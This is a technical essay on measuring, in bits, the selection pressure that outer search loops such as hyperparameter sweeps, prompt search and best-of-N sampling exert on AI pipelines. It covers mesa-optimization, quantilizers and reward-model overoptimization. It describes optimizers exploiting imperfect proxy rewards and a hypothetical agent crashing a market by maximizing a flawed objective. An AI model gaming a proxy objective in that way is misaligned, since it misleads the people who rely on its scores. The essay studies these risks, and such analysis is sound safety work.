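# How much optimization pressure outer search exerts on an AI pipeline

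## Outer search and gradient training in an AI pipeline

An AI pipeline is software that passes a task through several components, at least one of which is a machine-learning model. Researchers also use the term "compound AI system", which *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of the field, applies to any AI system with multiple interacting components. Developers can improve a pipeline in two ways. Gradient training adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) in small steps, using derivatives to choose the direction of each step that should improve some objective. An outer loop varies the pipeline's settings, prompts or choice of models, runs each version, and keeps whichever scores best, using no information except the scores. Both are forms of optimization, but they differ greatly in how much information they use and how much they can change.

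### A question-answering pipeline

A service that answers questions from a library of documents might have three components. The first, the retriever, splits the documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers (an embedding), and returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The second, the checker, labels each returned chunk relevant or irrelevant. The third is a language model that receives the relevant chunks and a prompt (a set of standing written instructions) and writes the answer. The retriever and checker resemble those in *RVR* (2026), a question-answering system whose checker is an off-the-shelf language model with a prompt and no further training.

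Some parts of such a pipeline stay fixed throughout development. These usually include the documents, the code that connects the components, and the weights of any model the developers rent from an outside provider.

Gradient training can change the weights of models that the developers hold. In *RVR* the retriever started as a general-purpose embedding model and went through 50,000 training steps. At each step the training program took a batch of questions with documents that answer them, measured how well the retriever told the right documents from wrong ones, and computed how small changes in the weights would affect that measure. It then adjusted the weights to improve the measure, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate.

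That leaves a list of choices for an outer loop. *Faster, Cheaper, Better* (2025) covers seven of them in a similar pipeline: the length of a chunk, the overlap between neighbouring chunks, the number of chunks to retrieve, the similarity threshold below which the pipeline ignores a chunk, the temperature of the language model (the randomness of its output), which of four language models writes the answer, and which of two models computes the embeddings. *Bandits in Prod* (2026) also includes a choice among three prompt templates: rules with examples, the same rules without examples, and a one-line instruction. A configuration is one complete set of such choices.

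Developers cannot simply run gradient training over the whole pipeline at once. The retriever either passes a chunk on or does not, and the language model outputs words, so gradually changing a setting often has no effect until it suddenly has a large one. This leaves no useful derivative to follow, which *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives as a main obstacle to tuning whole pipelines. An outer loop needs only the result of each run. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. Developers can tune its settings by checking whether it wins, without a formula linking those settings to its chance of winning.

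The line between outer search and gradient training is not always clear. Under extra assumptions, researchers can compute derivatives for certain settings as well as for weights. Reinforcement learning starts with only scores, as outer search does, but it commonly uses them to compute a direction in which to move the weights. In that form, it belongs with gradient training. Many projects also combine the two methods. Wu and colleagues use reinforcement learning for weights, a search over candidate texts for prompts, and sampling to choose the model. They accept a change only if the whole pipeline then scores better on a small validation set.

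### Three outer loops

The most familiar outer loop is the hyperparameter sweep. A hyperparameter is a setting that affects how a model learns or runs but that training does not adjust. *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, Google's guide for practitioners, defines a study as many trials, each of which runs one configuration from a predefined search space. Suppose the developers of the example pipeline want to test five chunk lengths and three values for the number of chunks to retrieve. They list the fifteen combinations, prepare the library at each chunk length, run the same few hundred questions through the pipeline under every combination, grade the answers, and keep the combination with the highest average grade.

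The grid search in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) covered chunk lengths from 32 to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and retrieval of 5, 10 or 25 chunks, with 500 questions for scoring. The researchers also searched over the settings of a graph-based retriever. They left out the neural network used in the full version of that method, because it would have needed retraining for every combination, at roughly 10,000 seconds for each split of the data. They assumed that the best settings found without the network would carry over to the full version.

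People do much of the work in a sweep before the first trial runs. Google's guide says that no existing algorithm can efficiently search all possible configurations without human guidance, and that most automated searches rely on a hand-designed search space.

The search space is less obvious for a prompt search, since almost any text could serve as a prompt. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) describes a minimal version of the method. A program draws a few solved examples at random and shows them to a language model, the proposer, which writes a candidate prompt. The pipeline then answers a fixed set of questions using that prompt. If the average score beats the best so far, the new prompt replaces the old one. Otherwise, the program discards it and draws new examples. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require several retrieval steps, Chen allowed 20 rounds of 50 questions each.

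Chen's loop changes no weights, and earlier scores do not affect what the proposer writes next. The procedure therefore amounts to best-of-N selection, drawing twenty candidates and keeping the best. Other prompt optimizers are adaptive, meaning that earlier results influence later candidates. In GEPA, one of the methods Chen compares, a language model reads the records of earlier runs, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.

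To choose among finished models, developers put each one into the pipeline in turn, run the same questions, and keep the one with the best score. They don't need to know how the models were made or why one does better.

This kind of choice is often made in an outer loop around gradient training. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) repeated its training runs at several learning rates and kept only the result with the best end-to-end score. Gradient training set the weights inside each run, and the outer loop only picked a run. Franceschi and colleagues regard this nesting as the distinguishing feature of hyperparameter optimization, because scoring a single configuration can require a complete training run. Outer loops tend to be short for the same reason. The fine-tuning study trained the retriever's embedding model and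 the language model jointly using learning rates it had found by tuning the two models one after the other, because trying every pair of rates would have taken too much computation.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers normally divide their examples into training, validation and test sets. Gradient training uses the training set, which in Chen's basic design also supplies the solved examples for the proposer. The outer loop scores configurations on the validation set. Developers use the test set only once, after both processes have finished, to estimate how well the chosen pipeline performs.

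The third set is necessary because a winning configuration usually scores well partly by luck, since some of the validation questions happened to suit it. Fresh questions remove that advantage, provided nobody selects on them. In one group of experiments, however, Chen follows an older protocol that takes the five prompts with the highest training reward and reports the best test score among them, which uses the test set for part of the selection. Chen acknowledges that the resulting figures are optimistic, but the comparison between methods still holds because both are treated the same way.

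### What a bit is

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, so picking one of four language models is a choice of two bits, and picking one cell of the fifteen-cell grid is a choice of about 3.9 bits.

Each bit also corresponds to halving a field of candidates. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) measures an optimizer's work by the number of times it can divide the search space in half. Candidates in a real search are seldom equally likely, so measuring actual selection takes more care than counting them.

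### Goal-directed structure

Selection matters for safety partly because of what it might produce. The example pipeline could respond in at least three ways when the checker rejects every chunk.

With a lookup rule, the pipeline uses a table to decide, for example, to fetch 25 chunks for a legal question and 10 for a medical one. A fixed procedure might reword the question and retrieve again, up to three times, and then report that the library holds no answer. This procedure takes several steps and reacts to what it retrieves, but it never compares possible actions. A planner lists the available actions (reword the question, search a second library, ask the user for details), predicts the result of each, and takes the one with the best predicted result.

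Only the planner contains goal-directed structure, meaning machinery that compares possible actions by their expected results and picks those that serve some end. All three designs might earn the same validation score, so the score alone is not enough to tell which one is in use. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search for ways of doing so, because its designer did that searching earlier. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented within it. Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously hard to define and that he and his colleagues chose this mechanistic definition for the paper. The paper leaves open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

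A search process can produce a system that itself searches. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer process the base optimizer, a resulting model that searches a mesa-optimizer, and the general phenomenon learned optimization. Whether it occurs should depend on the task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a model that plans. Chess has far too many positions for a table of good replies, so looking ahead helps.

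They capture the trade-off in a toy model. Suppose an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and the base optimizer has *P* bits of optimization to spend. Building a system that can do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f(x)* bits, and the remainder goes into tuning the system for the *N* situations. Each situation then receives

(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

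bits in total. Say *P* is 1,000 and a 10-bit searcher costs 200. With 10 situations, direct tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while building the searcher gives 80 + 10 = 90, so the searcher is a poor investment. With 100 situations the figures are 10 and 18, and the searcher wins. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. It does bring out a useful constraint, however: *P* must be at least as large as *f(x)*. A base optimizer with only 150 bits could not afford this searcher however varied the environment.

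The constraint applies to building a searcher from nothing, not to switching on one that already exists. If the language model in the pipeline can already plan when told to, a prompt asking it to list its options and compare their likely results may be enough, and choosing between that prompt and a plainer one takes a single bit. AlphaGo is an example of an outer loop strengthening an existing planner. Franceschi and colleagues report that its success depended critically on an automated search over its hyperparameters, but programmers had written its look-ahead search by hand.

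### Bounded services and tuning by outcomes

Much of the interest in these distinctions goes back to a debate about what form advanced AI will take. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that developers could get very general capabilities from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, rather than from a single agent that pursues its own goals. His standard example is translation, where the task ends once the text is translated, even if doing it well takes broad knowledge of the world. Developing new services would itself be a service, and Drexler counts automated hyperparameter search among the development tasks that machines had already begun to take over.

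He argues that strong optimization can make such services safer. Optimizing a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a load of passengers, and strongly optimizing a translation system for quality and efficiency should similarly remove any ability that does not help it translate. This argument requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalizes both the use of computing resources and effects outside the task. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that using many narrow services might make mesa-optimizers less likely, since internal search is less useful on restricted tasks.

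Ought (2022), a research organization working on AI for reasoning, expects strong pressure to tune the components of most digital systems for global metrics, because doing so nearly always improves the metric. The components then lose their separate meaning. Ought's example is MuZero, a game-playing program with one network that appears to model the game and others that appear to read the board and choose moves. Because training shaped all of them together for reward, none necessarily does what its label suggests. If internal planning also raises the global metric, tuning a collection of services by its outcomes could recreate the optimizer that Drexler hoped to avoid. Drexler acknowledges a similar risk, warning that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour and calling for further study of the conditions that would prevent it.

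Ought groups gradient descent and automated hyperparameter search as supervision of outcomes, and both do reward whatever works. But an outer loop gets only scores, runs a limited number of trials, and often searches a space that people defined beforehand, while the worry about recreated optimizers draws mostly on examples of gradient training. How strong is the outer loop's selection compared with that of gradient training, measured on the same scale? Can it build goal-directed structure that no component of the pipeline had before, or do outer loops supply too few bits for such design work, as Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*? And how little selection is enough when the structure already exists among the candidates?

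## Measuring selection in bits

An outer loop and a training run can be compared by their results, but not by steps or hours, because they work too differently. The baseline distribution gives the probability that each candidate would turn up if everyone ignored the metric, and it can be compared with the distribution of what the search returns. Selection is weak if the two distributions are much the same, and strong if the search nearly always returns something the baseline almost never produces. There are at least three ways to express this difference in bits, and they give different answers for the same search.

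### Three measures

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post, proposed putting all possible outcomes in order of preference and asking how small a target the process hit. In a pipeline search the validation score supplies the order. The rank measure of a result is then

−log₂ (share of the baseline that scores at least as well as the result).

A result that only one baseline candidate in 1,000 would equal or beat gets about 10 bits.

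The other two measures describe a whole search procedure and not a single result. Write *b(x)* for the probability of candidate *x* under the baseline and *s(x)* for the probability that the search returns it. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is standard in research on language models, is

Σ *s(x)* log₂ [*s(x)* / *b(x)*],

with the sum running over all candidates. It is the average log-ratio between the probabilities after selection and those before it, weighted by how often the search returns each candidate. The max-divergence is the largest of those log-ratios:

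log₂ max [*s(x)* / *b(x)*].

If selection makes no single candidate more than 100 times as likely, it can't make any group of candidates more than 100 times as likely either. The max-divergence therefore gives the largest factor by which selection raises the probability of any event.

All three measures agree in the simplest case. If a search always returns the best of 1,024 equally likely configurations, all three give 10 bits.

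### The best of 100 draws

Best-of-100 selection draws 100 candidates independently from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that no two scores tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the problem by replacing each candidate with its rank *u*, the share of the baseline that scores no higher. A random candidate's rank is uniform between 0 and 1, so the winner's rank is the largest of 100 uniform numbers. All 100 fall below a level *u* with probability *u*¹⁰⁰. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, 100*u*⁹⁹. Since the baseline density is 1 everywhere, this is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a candidate at rank *u*.

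By the rank measure, a winner at rank *u* scores −log₂(1 − *u*) bits. For one random draw, −ln(1 − *u*) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The largest of *N* such draws averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*, the harmonic number *H*_N. For *N* = 100, this is 5.19, or 7.5 bits after dividing by ln 2.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(100*u*⁹⁹) over the winners, which equals ln 100 plus 99 times the average of ln *u*. The average of ln *u* is −1/100 when *u* is the largest of 100 uniform numbers, so the divergence is ln 100 − 0.99, or 3.6 nats. A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give and equals 1.44 bits, so the divergence is 5.2 bits.

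The max-divergence is the easiest to compute. The factor 100*u*⁹⁹ is largest at the top of the ranking, where it equals 100, so the max-divergence is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works through an example in which the factor has the same maximum.

| Independent draws | Rank measure (average) | KL divergence (at most) | Max-divergence (at most) |
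|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 60,000 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 |

The KL divergence is lower than the max-divergence because it averages over all the winners, and many of them fall short of the top. Selection makes a candidate at the 99th percentile only 37 times as likely as before, and it makes one at the 95th percentile less likely. In 37% of searches, none of the 100 draws lands in the top 1%.

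The rank measure is highest for a different reason. On average, about 1% of the baseline lies above the winner, which would correspond to 6.7 bits, but occasionally a search finds a result far out in the tail by luck, and these results raise the average of the logarithm. Luck also explains the 1.4 bits in the top row, since a single random draw with no selection averages 1.4 bits. A rank measure of one or two bits is therefore not evidence of selection.

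These gaps stay almost fixed as the search grows. For large *N*, the rank measure is about log₂ *N* + 0.8 and the KL divergence is about log₂ *N* − 1.4, and each doubling of *N* adds roughly one bit to every column. The choice of measure matters a great deal for a search of two or three draws, but little for a search of a thousand, as long as both sides of a comparison use the same one.

### When candidates repeat

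Ties and repeats lower the figures. Before 2025, papers on language models commonly gave log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* as the exact KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The search returns the worse one only if all *n* draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As *n* grows, the probability of returning the better output rises from 1/2 toward 1, so the true KL divergence never exceeds one bit. The formula gives 5.2 bits at *n* = 100 and keeps growing.

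They also showed that if no output has a baseline probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ nats. With 100 draws, this guarantees an error below a hundredth of a nat if every candidate's baseline probability is below about one in two million. Long prompts written by a language model may well be that improbable, but cells of a grid are not.

If a search draws 100 cells at random, with repeats, from the example pipeline's fifteen-cell grid, it has a 99.9% chance of drawing the best cell at least once. When it does, all three measures equal the grid's 3.9 bits. The 5.2, 6.6 and 7.5 bits from the tie-free calculation do not apply, because the search cannot select more finely than the grid allows.

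### A ceiling for any property

For the question of whether outer loops build goal-directed structure, the useful quantity is the chance that the winner has some particular property, such as containing a planner. Let *p* be the share of the baseline that has the property. The winner can have it only if at least one of the *N* draws has it. All *N* draws lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so

Pr(winner has the property) ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≤ *Np*.

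The last step uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several events cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

This argument does not depend on the scores, so it holds for any metric, however noisy or badly chosen, with or without ties. But it assumes independent draws from a fixed baseline and therefore does not cover adaptive search.

If one configuration in a million contains a planner, the best of 100 contains one with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Even odds would take at least 693,000 draws, even with a metric that always ranks planners first. The simple cap, *Np*, is too loose for common properties. At *p* = 1% and *N* = 100 it gives 100%, while the exact expression, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, gives 63%.

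The *Np* bound is the max-divergence in another form, since it limits every event to an *N*-fold increase in probability. A small KL divergence gives much weaker protection because it is an average of log ratios, which can be low even when one outcome has become far more likely. For example, a process that returns a one-in-a-million design 30% of the time and otherwise behaves like the baseline has a KL divergence of about 5.1 bits, slightly less than the tie-free figure for best-of-100. But it makes the design 300,000 times as likely, while best-of-100 can make it at most 100 times as likely. Anyone who wants to rule out a rare outcome should therefore check the max-divergence or the number of independent draws, and be wary of relying on a low KL divergence.

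### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor used the same kind of ceiling to design a safer decision rule, the quantilizer. She wanted to avoid the extreme solutions that an agent may find when it maximizes a flawed objective, according to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. It sorts the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share *q*.

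Each action in that top share becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. A 0.01-quantilizer therefore has a max-divergence of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, the same as best-of-100 when no candidates tie. Its KL divergence is also 6.6 bits, because the probability of every action it can pick rises by the same factor. Best-of-100 has a lower KL divergence because it sometimes returns a candidate from outside the top 1%.

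The safety guarantee follows from the ceiling on the ratio. Suppose actions have a hidden, non-negative cost that the utility function leaves out. As MIRI reports, Taylor showed that the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of drawing from the base distribution. Best-of-100 has the same guarantee, because the selected action's cost cannot exceed the total cost of all 100 draws, which averages 100 times the cost of one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, treats sampling several outputs and returning the top one as a naive quantilizer. It notes that a single sample from a model of good human behaviour is very unlikely to do something catastrophic, but also very unlikely to solve a problem that no ordinary person could.

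Taylor also proved an optimality result. As paraphrased in a discussion of *explained simply quantilizers*, it says that someone who knows only that the base policy has a bounded expected loss cannot do better than quantilizing at gaining reward while limiting the worst-case expected loss. Best-of-*N* therefore gains slightly less reward under the same limit.

A limit of 100 times the base probability is reassuring only if disasters are rare enough under the base distribution. If the base distribution produces a disaster once in a billion draws, the limit is one in 10 million. If it produces a disaster once in 200 draws, the limit is one in two, and the guarantee is useless. MIRI notes this dependence on the base distribution and adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition also weakens the guarantee because the factors multiply. Two successive choices, each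 limited to a factor of 100, can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely.

### Objections to counting bits

This same dependence on the baseline is the most serious difficulty with all three measures, because changing the baseline can change the result absurdly. If the baseline picks each word of a 50-word prompt at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, any particular prompt has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰⁰, or 664 bits. If the baseline is instead a language model that writes an equally good prompt one time in 20, the same prompt counts as 4.3 bits.

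Yudkowsky noted that people give a high probability to solutions that seem obvious to them, so they see little optimization in them, even when a chimpanzee could hardly find them. A commenter on his post objected that the figure in bits depended more on the size of the problem space than on anything else. The objection has some force. If you double a search space by adding configurations that always crash, a best-of-100 search still gets 7.5 bits on average by the rank measure, even though about half its draws are now wasted and it tends to find a worse pipeline.

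The baseline should fit the question and be stated. For an outer loop, the natural baseline is what its proposer would produce without using the scores. The other 660 bits in the 50-word prompt came from training the language model that proposed it, so the loop should get no credit for them. With this baseline, the bits of two loops with different proposers measure movement from different starting points, so equal bits need not mean equally good or equally unusual pipelines.

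The baseline can at least be measured. *BOND* (2024), which trains language models to imitate best-of-*N* sampling, estimates an output's rank by drawing several outputs from the original model and counting how many score no higher. This worked well in its experiments, even with few samples. The method is less informative when selection is strong. If none of 1,000 baseline samples matches a result, the share of baseline outputs that would match it is probably below 0.3%, which means at least about 8 bits of selection, but the samples cannot distinguish 12 bits from 40. The same limit applies to the *p* in the *Np* bound. For a property rare enough to matter, developers will usually have to argue for a value of *p* rather than measure it.

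Another objection is that bits measure what a search achieved but not how much effort it took. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that his formula doesn't include the number of trials. One of them later distinguished power, which an observer can infer from outcomes, from effort or pressure, which depends on how the searcher works. Another compared a program that climbs the nearest hill with one that finds the highest peak in a mountain range. The second program seems more powerful, but both get the same number of bits if they reach points of equal rank. Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring only the space of outcomes, not its structure relative to a particular way of searching.

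The gap between effort and result can be wide for gradient training, but it is narrow for independent draws. A search that scores *N* candidates has a max-divergence of at most log₂ *N* bits, so effort sets an upper limit on the result. Returns diminish quickly, since the first 100 evaluations allow up to 6.6 bits and the next 100 raise that limit by only one bit.

A third complaint, which is correct, is that a number of bits doesn't show which property the search selected. Suppose 1% of configurations contain a planner. If planners always score highest, the best of 100 contains one 63% of the time, the highest possible rate. If planning has no relation to the score, the figure stays at 1%, however many candidates the program draws. If planners always score lowest, one wins only when all 100 draws are planners, which will never happen in practice. The three searches have the same *N* and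 the same bits by every measure. The *Np* bound can therefore exclude an outcome, but predicting one also requires knowing how the property affects the score.

### Does equal KL mean equal pressure?

The objections matter in practice when someone compares an outer search with a method that trains weights. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3 series language models. They studied what happens when developers optimize a model's answers against a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy, using either best-of-*n*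 sampling or PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and tracked the gold model's scores.

Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found two different curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In both curves the score rises and then falls, because the proxy is an imperfect stand-in for the gold model. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fit when they checked it up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

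Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach both the same gain and the later decline. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how each method moves away from the starting model. Best-of-*n* stays close to it, and the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model left by the previous step, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement is unrelated to reward, such as drift in wording or style, which adds to the KL divergence without changing the score. A tiny, well-aimed change, however, can alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL divergence. They concluded that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. One of them said in the comments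 on *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the paper's forum announcement, that they had used KL divergence mostly because earlier work did.

The correction by Beirami and colleagues can only widen the KL gap between PPO and best-of-*n*. Gao and colleagues calculated their best-of-*n* figures with the formula that later turned out to be an upper bound, so wherever it was off, best-of-*n* had used even less KL than they thought. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports that PPO uses much more KL than best-of-*n*.

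The proxy score, which both methods were optimizing, was a better yardstick. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, and later reached a higher peak gold score. This favours the rank measure, which also starts from the score achieved and only adds the step of converting it into a probability.

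The exact shape of the two curves may matter less than the difference in what the two methods require. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in *d*, the best-of-*n* form, fitted about equally well.

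Later theory suggests that reinforcement learning's extra KL divergence comes from how it works in practice, not from a difference in principle. Ideal reinforcement learning would find the distribution with the highest expected reward for a given KL divergence. Balasundaram and Rameshwar proved that best-of-*n* approaches this ideal as outputs grow long, with the difference per word shrinking to zero, provided that the reward is a sum of local terms and *n* grows exponentially with length. For short outputs the two can differ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible outputs in which the reward from best-of-*n* is visibly below the ideal for the same KL divergence until *n* reaches about 50.

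The most recent test, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), measures optimization pressure by KL divergence. It proves that if rewards under the baseline follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of *K* nats from the baseline can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2*K*), whatever method produced it. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, so its limit is 2.7σ. The best of 100 normal draws averages 2.5σ above the mean, so best-of-*N* uses its KL efficiently. Methods with equal KL have the same upper limit on improvement, but one that uses KL inefficiently will end up well below it.

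Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the same law fitted best-of-*N* and an idealized form of reinforcement learning almost equally well. The idealized form only reweights the 8,192 existing answers according to their proxy scores. The model's parameters don't change, so it cannot drift in ways unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues had blamed this wasteful drift for the difference between best-of-*N* and reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues leave the test with actual policy training to future work.

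## Degrees of freedom and evaluation budgets

The *Np* ceiling covers only independent draws from a fixed baseline, but many outer loops use earlier scores to decide what to try next. These adaptive searches are also limited by the capacity of a configuration, meaning the number of bits needed to specify it, and by the amount of information in the scores. The scores set a limit because a search that ignored them would return only what its proposer happens to produce. The smaller limit binds, so choosing among four language models remains a two-bit choice even if developers score each one on a million questions. A long prompt has room for thousands of bits, but twenty scores cannot determine them all.

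### What a configuration can hold

A setting with 16 distinguishable values holds four bits. Ten such hyperparameters hold 40 bits, enough for about a trillion configurations. A continuous setting such as a learning rate has infinitely many values in principle, but a search cannot tell very close ones apart. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) retrained eight configurations of an image classifier 128 times each. Among the better configurations, the error rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points, because each run used different random starting weights and a different data order. If the average error rates of two learning rates differ by less than that, a single run of each will not reliably show which is better.

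Many search spaces hold fewer than 40 bits, but even a small capacity can make a large practical difference. Franceschi and colleagues describe a space that Yogatama and colleagues used in 2015 for a program that labels product reviews positive or negative. Five discrete choices, such as whether to remove common words, allowed 72 combinations, or 6.2 bits. Two continuous settings added about eight more bits, counting four bits for each. With these roughly 14 bits, a simple logistic regression reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% for a convolutional neural network.

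Prompts can carry far more information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 500-token prompt can carry up to about 8,300. As with the 50-word prompt earlier, a language model's probabilities give a more realistic count. The model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and the sum of −log₂ of these probabilities is the number of bits in the prompt. If the same model is the baseline, this sum is also the KL divergence of a search that always returns that prompt. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) used this baseline to explain why prompts that developers tune on one set of examples tend to work on others.

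*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports probabilities for several prompts that ask a model to detect hate speech. One is "Does this input contain hate speech?", which has seven tokens if each word and the question mark count as one. It holds 116 bits by vocabulary size and 57 bits by the language model's probabilities, or 39 if the model first reads a short note saying that a prompt for hate-speech detection follows. A 30-word prompt that lists characteristics such as race and religion holds 120 bits after the same note, or about 3.2 for each word or punctuation mark. At that rate, a 500-token prompt would hold about 1,600 bits, a fifth of its count by vocabulary size. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a single prompt.

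The longer prompt has 81 more bits than the short one, but its test error was only slightly lower, at 14.1% against 14.5%. A third prompt, "Is this hate speech?", has only 25 bits and had an error of 11.2%. Much of a prompt's capacity is in wording choices that barely affect the score.

### Effective dimension

The same is true of hyperparameters. Franceschi and colleagues credit a 2012 article by Bergstra and Bengio with the argument that tuning problems often have low effective dimensionality, meaning that a few settings account for most of the variation in the score. Suppose developers have nine trials for two settings, only one of which matters. A three-by-three grid covers only three values of the important setting, repeating each three times, whereas nine random draws cover nine different values. Random search has since replaced the grid as the usual baseline for tuning methods.

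Franceschi and colleagues also calculate how many random draws a search needs to find a good configuration. In their example, a configuration is good if every setting that matters falls in the correct half of its range. With three settings that matter, one draw in eight is good, and 23 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of other settings in the pipeline doesn't change this figure. If ten settings mattered, the search would need 3,067 draws for the same chance. By the same reasoning, if only three of a sweep's ten settings matter, only 12 of its nominal 40 bits affect the score.

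Lourie and colleagues turn effective dimension into a number that researchers can estimate from the results of a random search. Near the best configuration, the loss (the error measure that the search tries to minimize) rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. The configurations within a gap *g* of the best possible loss therefore fill an ellipsoid whose width grows with √*g*. If *d* directions affect the loss, then

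share of configurations within *g* of the best ∝ *g*^(*d*/2).

Directions in which the loss is flat do not count toward *d*. Halving the remaining gap takes 2^(*d*/2) times as many random trials, or *d*/2 more bits of selection. The number of trials doubles if *d* is 2 and rises sixteenfold if *d* is 8.

To test the theory, they trained 1,024 configurations in each of three cases: a small language model with six settings, a text classifier with five and an image classifier with eight. The formula, with an added term for random variation between runs, closely matched the best 34% to 57% of configurations. A random search usually reaches that region within its first few trials, so the rule applies to most of a typical sweep. It stops being useful once the gap is about as small as the variation between runs, because further gains in the best score are then mostly luck.

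Effective dimension may also be low for the text that surrounds a language model. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided an agent's harness, the standing text that guides it at each step, into four parts: a role, a task strategy, format rules for actions, and control rules for noticing and correcting mistakes. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter language model with fixed weights to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They tuned one part at a time with GEPA, which rewrites prompts after reading records of failures, using 32 rollouts (single attempts at a task) for each part.

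Without any added text, the agent completed 64.2% of 134 test tasks. Tuning only the control rules raised this to 76.1%, with 22 tasks gained and 6 lost. Tuning the role added 3.0 points, and tuning the strategy or the format rules added 0.7 points each, but none of these three gains was statistically significant. The successful control text was short and told the agent to avoid repeating actions that had no effect, open closed containers before taking things from them, check that it was holding an object before placing it, and stop when the task was done.

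The researchers also tuned all four parts with 64 rollouts, 16 for each part, and gained almost nothing. GEPA needs six rollouts to compare an old and a new text on three tasks, and about ten more to check an accepted text on the validation set. Sixteen rollouts were enough for at most one such cycle, and GEPA accepted no change to any part. Spreading a small budget evenly over many degrees of freedom can be worse than concentrating it on the one that matters, although developers first have to find out which one that is.

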